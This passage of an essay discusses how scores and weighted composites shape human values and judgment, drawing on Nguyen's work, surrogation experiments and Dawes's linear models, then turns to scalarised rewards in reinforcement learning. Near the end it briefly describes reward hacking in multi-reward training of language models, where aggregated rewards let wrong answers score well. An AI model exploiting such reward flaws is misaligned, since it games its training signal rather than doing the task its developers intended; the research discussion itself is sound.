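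It matters which argument is correct. Suppose the Air Force commander adopts headquarters' points as his own priorities, and they happen to suit his unit very well. If Nguyen's argument about fit is correct, he has lost little so far, although he may fail to notice when the unit's circumstances change. If the argument about autonomy is correct, he is as badly off as a commander whose points are absurd.

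### Consent, outside sources and motivation

People often choose to let a score shape their values, as when they buy a Fitbit because they expect the number to change what they want. Nguyen agrees that this consent is genuine but argues that it doesn't make capture harmless, because the harm comes from the content of the value. He compares the value to the licence agreement on a phone, which the user can accept or refuse as a whole but cannot edit. Consent still makes a practical difference, because a person who chose a Fitbit can take it off, while a mechanic in the Strategic Air Command could not opt out of the points.

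Another objection is that all values come from outside, as when children learn theirs from parents and teachers. Nguyen accepts this too, but he thinks a value from a friend or family can be a starting point, whereas a metric stays the same however long a person lives with it. The friend who taught him to enjoy jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly the same things in it as she did.

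Defenders of scores also argue that scores motivate people. The game designer Jane McGonigal argues that points and levels can make monotonous tasks fun, and people use the language app Duolingo because they would otherwise give up. If a score helps someone do what she already wanted to do, it seems to increase her control over her life. Nguyen concedes that such scores often work. He says they attract people because people with a score know exactly what to aim for and how well they have done, and can easily explain their success to others. He considers these real benefits that can outweigh the drawbacks.

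In principle, a person could use a score for motivation without letting it replace their judgment, by treating it as a tool and reviewing it every few months. It is unclear how much motivation would remain, because a score may motivate people partly because they don't question it. A walker who regularly asks whether steps are what matters may find it easier to stay on the sofa.

Nguyen proposes using standardised values where people need to coordinate on a large scale, as with vaccination or carbon emissions, and keeping them out of matters like fitness or family life, where people have little need to want the same thing. He expects some loss even in shared projects. In a lightly fictionalised example, humanities staff at his university joined forces against budget cuts and settled on two demands, 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour.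 Nguyen would have liked to push for creative work too, but the group had no way to track it from year to year. The staff had set these targets themselves, but their values still became simpler, because a large group can only pursue targets that all its members understand in the same way.

### Games and *The Score*

In January 2026 Nguyen published a book for general readers, *The Score*, which asks why scores bring so much pleasure in games and so much misery at work. He attributes the difference mostly to control. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about the book, a game's definition of success is temporary, and players can discard it whenever they like. A player may desperately want to win for an hour, then forget about the points. Nguyen uses the term "striving play" for one form of this, in which people adopt the wish to win so they can enjoy the struggle. Employees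 can't drop a performance target so easily, because they may lose their jobs if they ignore it.

This adds to the 2024 paper. A chess player in the middle of a game lets an outside standard, unmodified, dominate her reasoning, and nobody would think she had lost her values. The harm therefore seems to require both that a person pursues a score single-mindedly and that she continues to do so beyond the time or place she meant to limit it to.

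The book also describes how Nguyen himself was captured. Nobody at his university told him to care about philosophy journal rankings, but everyone talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success meant climbing the list. His writing bored him so much that he nearly left the profession after ten years. He still catches himself wanting to reduce his child's screen time, even though the device counted every minute alike, whether his child was watching silly videos or making elaborate buildings in the game Minecraft. His own screen time once soared because he was reading two translations of Kant on a tablet.

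*The Score* is more tentative about remedies. Nguyen recommends some ironic distance from scores, such as remembering that one wants subscribers in order to communicate, and being willing to give up some of them to communicate better. He has also let students in his class on technology and design ethics decide together how he should grade them. He thought their system was quite good, but he valued their argument about what grades are for even more.

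Reviewers liked Nguyen's book more than its advice. Its publisher, Penguin Random House, has collected extracts from reviews, and nearly all are admiring. One of the reviewers, Stuart Jeffries of the *Financial Times*, gave the book five stars but doubts that playful rebellion will stop scoring systems from hollowing out people's values. W. Eric Martin, who writes about board games, is more critical in *Book Review* (2026). He complains of repetition and notes that Nguyen writes "I don't have a great answer here" when he finally reaches the question in his subtitle, *How to Stop Playing Somebody Else's Game*.

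Martin's main objection is that metrics are not scoring systems. The scoring rules of a board game are part of the game, but a list of countries by national income, he argues, is not a verdict until somebody treats it as one. This is a fair point about raw figures. It is less convincing about composite scores, because a magazine that weights reputation against jobs, adds up the results and ranks the schools has delivered a verdict.

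Nguyen and Martin also disagree about BoardGameGeek, a website that ranks board games by its users' ratings. Nguyen calls it the best use of rankings he has seen, because he believes its serious users pay little attention to the overall ranking. Martin, who has received many notes from users and seen many publishers advertise their rank, strongly disagrees. If he is right, even people who play with scores for fun can come to take one seriously.

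### Experiments on surrogation

Accounting researchers have studied a narrower effect called surrogation, in which managers treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. For example, if a company measures customer satisfaction with a survey, a manager might make decisions as though the survey score were satisfaction itself. Surrogation can show up in a single decision, whereas value capture is a lasting change in what a person cares about. Researchers can test for surrogation in an experiment.

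Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation* and ran two experiments on how pay affects it. They drew on a psychological theory that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. It is easier to tell whether a decision raises a score than whether it serves the company's strategy. The researchers predicted that managers would surrogate most when their pay depended on one measure of a strategic goal, and less when it depended on several measures of the same goal. Both experiments supported this prediction.

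Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested pay in a different setting. Eighty online workers each played the general manager of a city's water plant. A consultant offered nine ways to cut the cost of treating the water. All were within acceptable limits, but lower quality could harm residents who were very old, very young or ill. Half the participants received a fixed extra payment worth \$5, and half received a bonus of 20 per cent of the plant's savings. The study also varied the city council that they worked for. Some had a rigid council that wanted the largest savings whatever the consultant warned, and others had a flexible one that took warnings into account. Akinyele counted a higher-numbered option as more surrogation, and the averages were these:

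| Pay | Rigid council | Flexible council | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4.85 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Share of savings | 7.20 | 6.76 | 6.98 |

The bonus moved the average choice by 2.4 options, a large effect of about one standard deviation. The council made little difference, and a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.345).

However, the bonus paid people directly for savings. A participant who understood that cheap water was not the goal could still have picked option 8 for the money, just as the lecturer could seek good reviews for her pay. The experiment shows that people follow incentives even when residents' health is at stake, but it can't show whether they forgot about the residents. To find that out, an experimenter would have to measure what participants believe or remove the pay.

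Bentley's *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (2019) summarises earlier findings that people paid on an imperfect measure tend to believe it reflects reality more closely than it does, so the measure affects their beliefs as well as their conduct. *Surrogation*, a study of measurement and mental effort, found that the mere presence of a measure led managers to surrogate, or treat the measure as the thing it was meant to represent, even when nobody was paid on it. Of these experimental results, this one comes closest to Nguyen's claim because the effect appeared without a financial incentive.

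*An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2022) found support for the idea that surrogating a measure for the goal takes less mental effort than keeping the goal in mind. The researchers scanned the brains of people thinking about measures and about goals. The difference in brain activity resembled the known difference between reading concrete words and abstract ones. Greater brain activity and slower responses were associated with less surrogation. This correlation doesn't prove that making people think harder would stop them from surrogating, but it fits the view that a measure is attractive because it is easy to think about.

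Several changes reduced surrogation. Bentley found less of it when people could add a written explanation to their figures, even though nobody could verify what they wrote. In an experiment reported in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, managers who could modify their performance measures as circumstances changed surrogated less and made better decisions about investing in innovation, particularly when the business environment was changing quickly. A follow-up by Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that managers surrogated less when they had helped to select the strategy. Akinyele found that taking part in the discussion without making the selection did not reliably reduce surrogation.

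These results fit Nguyen's argument fairly well. People who can adjust a measure, or explain what it misses, seem to remember that it stands for something else. The follow-up by Choi and colleagues suggests that a consultation before headquarters sets the weights may do little for the people subject to them.

None of these later studies repeats the 2012 experiments exactly, so they support the general idea more than the particular finding about several measures. Some caution is reasonable, because Zwaan, Nosek and Errington report that a large project tried to replicate 274 claims from social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018 and succeeded with 55 per cent of them.

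### What the weights add

Choi and colleagues compared one measure of a goal with several separate measures of the same goal, so their finding does not directly support composite scores, which combine the measures into one number. A manager who sees three indicators of customer satisfaction, one up and two down, is reminded that none of them is satisfaction itself. He loses that reminder if the company shows him only their total. However, a manager whose bonus depends on three measures can always add up the dollars, and that sum is a composite. Perhaps a composite does little harm when people can still see its parts. A direct test would give one group of managers a weighted total and another group the same measures separately, then compare what they believe about the goal.

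A composite also makes comparisons in advance that a single metric leaves to the person using it. The friends on holiday adopted one value from their Fitbits, but they still had to decide how many steps an opera was worth, even if they decided badly. Ridgway thought it an advantage that managers would no longer have to make such comparisons, and for Nguyen that relief is one of the attractions that lead people to internalise a metric.

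Grades are a familiar case. In written comments, a teacher can praise a student's originality, criticise her clarity, and consider whether she wants to become a nurse or a lawyer. A grade combines all of this into one mark, and a grade point average combines the marks for all her classes. A student who makes the average her goal accepts that a high mark in an easy subject makes up for poor understanding in another. She also has a reason to avoid a subject she would find difficult but fascinating.

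The change to the *U.S. News* formula in 2023 shows how completely a person can take over someone else's trade-offs. Suppose law school A scores 90 on reputation and 70 on jobs, school B scores 70 and 90, and they are equal on everything else. Under the old weights of 0.40 for reputation and 0.14 for jobs, A was ahead by

$$0.40 \times 20 - 0.14 \times 20 = 5.2 \text{ points}.$$

With the new weights of 0.25 and 0.33, B is ahead by 1.6 points. An applicant who uses the ranking as a tool might have noticed the new formula and asked which version was closer to what she wanted. An applicant who assumes the higher-ranked school is the best one would have switched from A to B, even though she had learned nothing new about either school and her hopes for a legal career had not changed.

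Such an applicant may not know that she has adopted any trade-offs, because she sees only the order of the schools. The same could happen to a government that took its development rank as its idea of progress. Most officials would find the 51 cents that Ravallion calculated for a year of life in Zimbabwe absurd, but only because they have their own view to compare it with. An official who merely wanted a higher rank would still have that view.

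Nguyen's argument about fit applies especially to weights. Two applicants may both want a law school that offers good teaching, a good job and manageable debt, but disagree about how much debt a better job is worth because one has children to support and the other has rich parents. They could share a list of criteria but not a set of weights, and neither can change the weights the magazine chose.

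People who let a score replace their judgment are probably better off with one that sensibly weights several things that matter than with one that measures a single thing. If the friends' wristbands had scored evenings with friends as well as steps, they might have gone to the opera. But a composite score also gives people less reason to notice that anything is missing, since the holiday would have gone smoothly and nobody would have complained about the wristbands.

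## When a fixed formula judges better than a person

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts with formulas at predicting outcomes researchers could check, such as how well a student would do. The formulas were usually more accurate. Psychologists have since collected more evidence against the idea that people weigh several goals reasonably well for themselves, which critics of composite scores tend to assume.

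Later reviews also favoured formulas. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked at 136 studies and judged formulas "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the remaining studies, more than half of the total, the difference was small or favoured the experts.

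### Students, patients and bankrupt firms

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a typical case. In 1969, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students on a five-point scale from "dropped out" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original opinions of the students correlated only 0.19 with these ratings. A weighted sum of each applicant's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and college selectivity correlated 0.38, with weights fitted to some students and tested on others. An equally weighted sum of the same three measures correlated 0.48.

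The committee's figure is uncertain because a change in its rating scale left only 23 students to compare, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. But the same pattern appeared in other tasks. The table shows correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect.

| Task | People | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
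|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing neurosis or psychosis from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

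A "model of the judge" is a weighted sum that imitates one person's predictions as closely as possible. In all five tasks, the model predicted better than the person it imitated, apparently because it applied the person's policy more consistently. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan then drew 10,000 sets of weights at random for each task, fixing only the direction of each variable, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. On average, the random weights predicted at least as well as the people in every task. The judges' sense of how much each variable mattered seems to have added very little.

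Bankers did better than most experts, but a simple rule beat most of them. Forty-three loan officers examined five financial ratios for each of 60 firms and tried to pick the 30 that would go bankrupt within three years. They classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly on average. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent correctly, and only nine officers did better.

People still have to decide what goes into the formula. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded the features of each biopsy and also rated the disease's overall severity. Their overall ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the coded features did predict survival. Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find.

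### Why equal weights do so well

It seems odd that weights should matter so little after all the trouble designers take over them. Take two uncorrelated dimensions with the same spread, and compare a score that weights them 0.7 and 0.3 with one that weights them equally. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.3}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{0.7^2 + 0.3^2}} = 0.93,$$

so they put people in nearly the same order. If the dimensions themselves correlate at 0.5, the figure rises to 0.97. Dawes describes this as a "flat maximum": near the best weights, changing them barely reduces accuracy.

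Fitted weights also have a weakness that equal weights avoid. A statistician who fits weights to a small sample partly fits its accidents. According to Dawes, it takes 15 or 20 cases per variable before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. The table is consistent with this. Fitted weights won on psychiatric diagnosis, where there were 861 patients and 11 test scores, and lost at Illinois, where there were 90 students and 10 variables. (Equal weighting makes sense only if the variables have the same spread, since otherwise their effective weights would differ.)

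In 1976 the statistician Howard Wainer published an "equal weights theorem", which set a very low upper limit on how much accuracy people should expect to lose by using equal weights. Connolly (1979), in *A Measurement Model Approach to the Construction of Simple Linear Composite Measures*, reports that Laughlin showed Wainer had understated the loss by a factor of two, and that Pruzek and Frederick showed the theorem was less general than he had claimed. Wainer still held that equal weights were almost always adequate.

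Dawes adds the condition that the dimensions should not be negatively correlated. If the two dimensions in the example had a correlation of −0.9, the correlation between the two scores would fall from 0.93 to 0.50. Dimensions are likely to be negatively correlated when goals conflict, as when a hospital saves more pneumonia patients by prescribing more antibiotics, so the choice of weights matters most when the trade-off between goals is hardest.

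Connolly thought routine equal weighting was "hazardous" for another reason. Suppose each of $k$ equally good measures reflects the quality of interest, an irrelevant influence that they all share, and some random error of its own. Two intelligence tests, for example, may both depend partly on how well people read the instructions. The correlation between the average of the measures and the true quality is

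$$\frac{\sigma_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_y^2 + \sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2/k}},$$

where $\sigma_y^2$, $\sigma_m^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the quality, the shared influence and the random error. Adding measures shrinks the error but leaves the shared influence untouched. If that influence varies as much as the quality does, the correlation can never exceed 0.71.

Two measures can agree even if neither measures what it is meant to. Two tests that correlate at 0.71 might both be good measures of intelligence, in which case their average would correlate with it at about 0.91. Or both might measure only reading, in which case their average would not measure intelligence at all. Someone who only adds up the scores can't tell which is true.

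### A bank that let supervisors choose the weights

A study of bonuses at a bank suggests that personal judgment can also go wrong in performance scores. Global Financial Services, an international retail bank, used a balanced scorecard, a set of measures that covers areas such as finance, customers and operations. Its American branches used the scorecard from 1996, according to the contents list of Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* (2002). To set each bonus, the bank had to turn many measures into one sum of money, and it let supervisors decide how.

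Ittner, Larcker and Meyer followed the plan for several years and published their results in 2003. In Martin's summary, the supervisors gave more weight to financial measures and to measures with targets. They did not favour the non-financial measures that best predicted later financial results. They also considered factors outside the scorecard, ignored some of its measures, and changed their criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

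Complaints don't prove favouritism. A supervisor might adjust a bonus because a branch lost customers when a local factory closed, while colleagues at other branches saw only that someone with worse figures had been paid more. But the neglect of measures that predicted results is harder to excuse. Meyer argues elsewhere that a measure should count as a performance measure only if it has predicted economic performance in the past.

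Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, found that managers given no weights for a set of measures apply their own and are unlikely to use every measure. Their decisions did not always reflect the factors they had called important at the start. So an organisation that drops its formula can't assume that people will judge by the priorities they state.

Better information may help without a fixed formula. *Multitasking and the Benefits of Objective Performance Measurement* reports a field experiment in a retail bank where managers could see profits only for a whole branch and used their own judgment to divide bonuses. When some managers got figures for individual employees, effort and financial performance rose, mainly in larger branches. The experiment tested the value of measuring individuals, not who should set the weights.

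### Predictions and targets

The people in Dawes's studies had little reason to raise the scores that he later calculated. The Oregon students had entered the department between 1964 and 1967, before he tested his weighted sums on their records. The firms in the bankruptcy study had drawn up their accounts without knowing that he would score them by their ratio of assets to liabilities. But people judged by a performance score usually know about it and benefit from raising it, so Goodhart's law applies.

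Weights that hardly affect a prediction can also have a large effect on effort. In the example above, equal weights and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 produce nearly the same ranking. Yet in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a lecturer whose research moderately interferes with her teaching stops teaching entirely if the weight on teaching falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Predictions can also be checked. The Oregon department could wait and see how its students turned out, but no later event will show whether reputation should make up 40 or 25 per cent of a law school's score.

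Dawes recommended equal weights even when there is no outcome to check them against, and gave an example from Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted a hollow-point bullet that would stop an attacker more reliably, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers what mattered to them, and ballistics experts then rated each bullet on stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three ratings equally. The bullet with the highest score had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury, and the city council accepted it.

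The weights may have contributed little to this success, because only eight bullets were Pareto-optimal and Dawes notes that any weighting would have chosen one of them. The greater benefit probably came from letting policymakers decide what a bullet should do and leaving the ballistics to experts. Gaming was also less of a risk because the formula scored objects rather than people, although a manufacturer might try to raise its bullets' scores if other cities adopted the formula.

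### Applicants and borrowers who know the formula

Universities use admissions formulas to predict how well applicants will do, but applicants can also try to raise their scores. Dawes knew of four American universities that used a weighted sum to screen applicants, though all of them left the final choice to human judgment. He answered many objections to the practice, but did not discuss applicants who learn the formula and take easier courses or pay for test coaching.

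Connolly's equation gives an idea of how much applicants' efforts to raise their scores could harm the formula's predictions, if skill at raising scores is treated as the shared influence. Coaching that helps every applicant equally leaves their order unchanged, so the formula predicts as well as before. Coaching does harm when it helps some applicants more than others, for example because only the rich can afford it. If scores vary as much because of coaching as because of ability, adding more measures that coaching also improves cannot raise the formula's correlation with ability above 0.71. But some efforts to raise scores are welcome, because studying can improve both grades and preparation for graduate school.

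Borrowers can also act to improve the figures that lenders judge them by. A firm with assets of \$150 million and liabilities of \$100 million has an asset-to-liability ratio of 1.5. If it uses \$50 million of its cash to repay debt the day before it prepares its accounts, the ratio rises to 2, and it can borrow the money back the following week. A bank that lent on this ratio alone might soon find that it predicts bankruptcy less well. But a borrower who pays bills on time to improve a credit score is doing what lenders want.

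The danger therefore depends largely on how easily people can raise the inputs without changing the outcome. An undergraduate average covers three and a half years of work, as Dawes points out, which makes it much harder to manipulate than one day's accounts.

A fair comparison also has to include the ways people game human judges. Applicants rehearse for interviews, and employees can gain by pleasing a supervisor who chooses the weights. The firm's repayment would mislead a loan officer who relies on the published accounts, just as it would distort the formula's score, although the officer could ask where the cash had gone.

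Even a formula with no reward attached can change what people think. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes how Dawes predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they fought from how often they made love. In a study of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy ones fought more often than they made love, compared with only 2 of the 30 happy ones. The score's correlation with happiness was 0.40 in an Oregon study and 0.81 in a Texas study. Dawes suspected that the Texas figure was higher because people there rated their happiness after keeping count. One woman decided to divorce when she saw her totals. She may have learned something true about her marriage from them, or she may have let them replace her own judgment.

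### Exceptions and changes of aim

The case for a formula is strongest where people need the same treatment. A committee that admits someone with a low score because of a special talent also turns away someone with a higher score, whose talents it may never have looked for. Dawes thought it unethical to make such exceptions lightly. In 1970 he proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts among Oregon's departments and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". The committee adopted a points system six months later, after realising that it could not defend cuts based on intuition.

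A formula can't supply knowledge that its designers left out. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) argues that even "objective" measures of work depend on judgment, because somebody has to decide which parts of a job matter. An army mechanic and a dealership mechanic may do identical repairs, but only the army will also care about military bearing. Someone who knows the workplace can see what matters there and notice when it changes.

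People can also change their minds about what they are trying to achieve. The Oregon formula predicted faculty ratings, and it could do so very well even if the faculty overrated students who resembled themselves. A professor who began to suspect this would need to choose a different goal, because predicting the ratings more accurately would not remove the bias.

The bank's supervisors could make such changes, but employees had no reliable way to tell a change of aim from favouritism. The Strategic Air Command revised its points every year for all units, which left room for judgment about its aims while protecting units from a commander's favouritism.

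## What a weighted reward can express and whose trade-offs it fixes

The Oregon faculty could choose a new goal if they stopped trusting their ratings. A reinforcement learning system cannot do this, because its designers express the goal as a reward before training starts. Training ignores any trade-off the reward leaves out, and the trade-offs it contains will affect everyone who later uses the system.

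### Why training usually needs one number

To improve a policy, training needs a way to tell which of two policies is better. With a single reward, the better policy is the one that collects more of it on average. With two rewards, one policy might collect 8 and 3 and another 5 and 6, so neither is better on both. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain that somebody then has to supply a scalarisation function, a rule that turns the separate totals into one number.

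The usual rule, linear scalarisation, is a weighted sum of the objectives' total rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes linear rules as "by far the most popular" for such problems. They are convenient because combining the rewards at each step and then adding up the results gives the same score as combining the totals. Designers can therefore give an ordinary learning algorithm a single reward at each step.

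Other rules don't allow this. Suppose a robot delivers one parcel to each of two villages, one after the other, and its designers score it by how many parcels the village with fewer gets. Over the whole trip, each village gets one parcel, so the score is 1. But at each step one village gets nothing, so each step scores 0 and the total is 0.

In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), researchers trained language models to search for documents before answering a question. One version of their reward scored the answer's closeness to the correct one and the progress of the search, each from 0 to 1, then added 0.25 times the search score to the answer score. An answer that scores 0.7 after a perfect search gets 0.95, which is more than an answer that scores 0.9 after a search that found nothing. The researchers chose 0.25 partly so that a perfect answer would always beat a worthless one. They also tried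 several values on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often the bonus changed which answer got the higher reward.

### A compromise that no weights select

Suppose the robot delivers medicine to villages A and B. It can spend the day in A and deliver 10 parcels there, spend the day in B and deliver 10 there, or travel between them and deliver 4 in each. The three policies return (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The third is Pareto-optimal because either of the others would leave one village with less.

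If the weight on A is $w$ and the weight on B is $1-w$, the two extreme policies score $10w$ and $10(1-w)$, and the compromise scores 4. At least one of the weights is always a half or more, so one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, and the compromise never has the highest score.

If the robot were faster and could deliver 6 parcels in each village, any weight on A between 0.4 and 0.6 would select the compromise. On a graph, (6, 6) lies above the straight line between the two extremes and (4, 4) lies below it. No weighted sum can select a policy below such a line. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains policies for a range of weights, lists this among its limitations.

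The robot could also toss a coin every morning to decide which village to serve. Each village would then get an average of 5 parcels a day instead of the 4 it gets under the compromise, so the compromise would no longer be Pareto-optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows that, in general, if policies can include chance, every Pareto-optimal policy has the highest score under some set of weights.

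Training may still not find the policy the designers want. With equal weights, the coin toss and both extremes all score 5, so training could settle on any of them. With unequal weights, one of the extremes scores highest. Roijers and colleagues cite a theorem that for any single reward of the standard kind, at least one best policy involves no chance, so no weighted reward can make the coin toss the only best policy.

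The average of 5 also hides that on any given day one village gets nothing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give the example of a commuter who wants to balance speed, cost and comfort. The commuter might want that balance over many trips or on every trip, and these call for different methods. The table scores the robot's policies under three rules.

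| Policy | Average for A | Average for B | Equal weights | Smaller of the two averages | Average of each day's smaller number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both villages | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Designers who use a non-linear rule based on the worse-off village will choose the coin toss if they apply the rule to long-run averages, and the compromise if they apply it to each day. If patients need their medicine daily, only the last column gives the right answer.

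### The dispute over a single reward

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. It gives the example of an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and invent new technology. The reward is a single number, which the paper says could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk.

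Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighted sums have the blind spot described above and that a single number cannot represent some priorities. They also argued that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that a single reward is the special case with only one objective. The pebble collector reminded them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity to make paperclips.

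Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology is weaker. They point out that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the brain does not weigh the two in a fixed ratio. But a single reward can depend on the animal's state, giving food more weight when the animal is hungry. The example is therefore stronger evidence against fixed weights than against using a single number.

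Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when a single reward is enough. They started from an older claim by Richard Sutton, one of the four researchers, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one reward. On their interpretation, this is true of a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences compare histories (sequences of observations and actions) and gambles between histories:

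1. Completeness: given any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is better than Y, a coin toss between X and Z is better than a coin toss between Y and Z.
4. Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
5. Temporal indifference: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

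The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and guarantee that every whole history can be assigned a value. The fifth makes it possible to build that value from rewards that each depend only on the latest step.

A reasonable goal can break the independence axiom, as the villages example shows. Someone who judges policies by the worse-off village's average prefers serving both villages, which scores 4, to serving only A, which scores 0. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin and serves only B if it lands heads. If it serves both villages on tails, the averages are (2, 7), and if it serves only A on tails, they are (5, 5). The same person now prefers serving only A on tails, because the worse-off village averages 5 instead of 2. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for goals with a constraint, such as maximising one reward while keeping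 another above a minimum.

This reversal isn't obviously irrational, because a fair coin gives both villages the same chance of a full delivery. The theorem states the conditions a person's goals must meet for one reward to express them, but it cannot show that people's goals meet those conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that anyone who accepts Sutton's claim has to hold that all goods can be compared. A person who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared would disagree with the first axiom.

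In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that, for goals that combine several rewards, if a single reward for states and actions ranks all policies as the designers would, then some weighted sum does too. Designing a different single reward therefore doesn't avoid the limits of weighted sums. It can't rank policies by the average of the worse-off village, except in special cases such as when one village always gets less. It usually can't put one objective strictly ahead of another either.

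Skalse and Abate also found that such a reward cannot express the standard kinds of risk aversion, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 parcels to an even chance of 11 or none. This finding need not contradict Silver and colleagues, because it depends on what the robot keeps track of. If its state includes the number of parcels delivered so far, the designers can reward each increase in the square root of that number. The guaranteed 5 parcels are then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average. Bowling and colleagues agree that adding information to the state solves some of these problems. Adding information doesn't help with the worse-off village's average, because that goal breaks the independence axiom.

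One reward can therefore express a very wide range of goals, as Silver and colleagues argued, but not all of them, as Vamplew and colleagues argued. McGill University's lecture slides *Reward is Enough* suggest that "Interaction + Goals are enough" may be a better slogan, which leaves open whether the goals fit into one number.

### Finding a reward that works

Even when a suitable reward exists, the designers may not be able to write it down. Skalse and Abate point out that any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation is the best policy under some reward. If such a policy serves both villages, the designers could get the robot to follow it by giving the robot a point whenever it does what the policy would do. But they would need to know the policy already, and then they would have little need to train the robot.

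A reward like this also gives little information about which of the other policies are better. Skalse and Abate think this matters because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones sensibly. Their example is an instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point. In a known building, designers could list every place from which return is possible and penalise the robot for going anywhere else. But no single reward would work in every building, and reinforcement learning is often meant for places that the designers don't know.

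Vamplew and colleagues similarly argue that someone could describe everything a squirrel does as maximising survival, but that this description wouldn't help an engineer build a reward that produces squirrel-like behaviour.

Algorithms can help when the designers' preferences are already clear. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) presents efficient methods for determining whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, constructing one. Bowling and colleagues describe a method that turns preferences satisfying their axioms into a reward. Both approaches need the preferences as input, and supplying them is often the hardest part.

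Designers often guess the weights, train a policy, look at what it does and adjust the weights. Hayes and colleagues call this "a semi-blind manual process", because doubling the weight on a power station's output won't necessarily double the output, and designers may stop at the first acceptable policy without seeing better ones. They cite two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining speed and smoothness and found some better policies.

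Choosing between actual outcomes can also be easier than setting weights in advance. Roijers and colleagues imagine planners considering a train line that would spoil a beautiful view. An economist could price the view by measuring how much nearby house prices fell, but the planners might find it more natural to look at several complete plans and pick one.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) describes combining rewards for language models as "an engineering choice" that developers tune for each project, assuming that some setting will work. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) notes that equal weights give the same reward to a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format. Li and colleagues also point out that even a Pareto-optimal result may not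 be good enough. If a model gets rewards for correctness and brevity, a short wrong answer can be Pareto-optimal because no correct answer is as short.

### Whose judgment a reward replaces

A robot that learns from scratch has no judgment of its own for a reward to displace. Whether a language model has any is an open question, because it learns from a great deal of human writing before it is trained on a reward. By then it can already produce arguments about what matters, and the reward may change which ones it produces.

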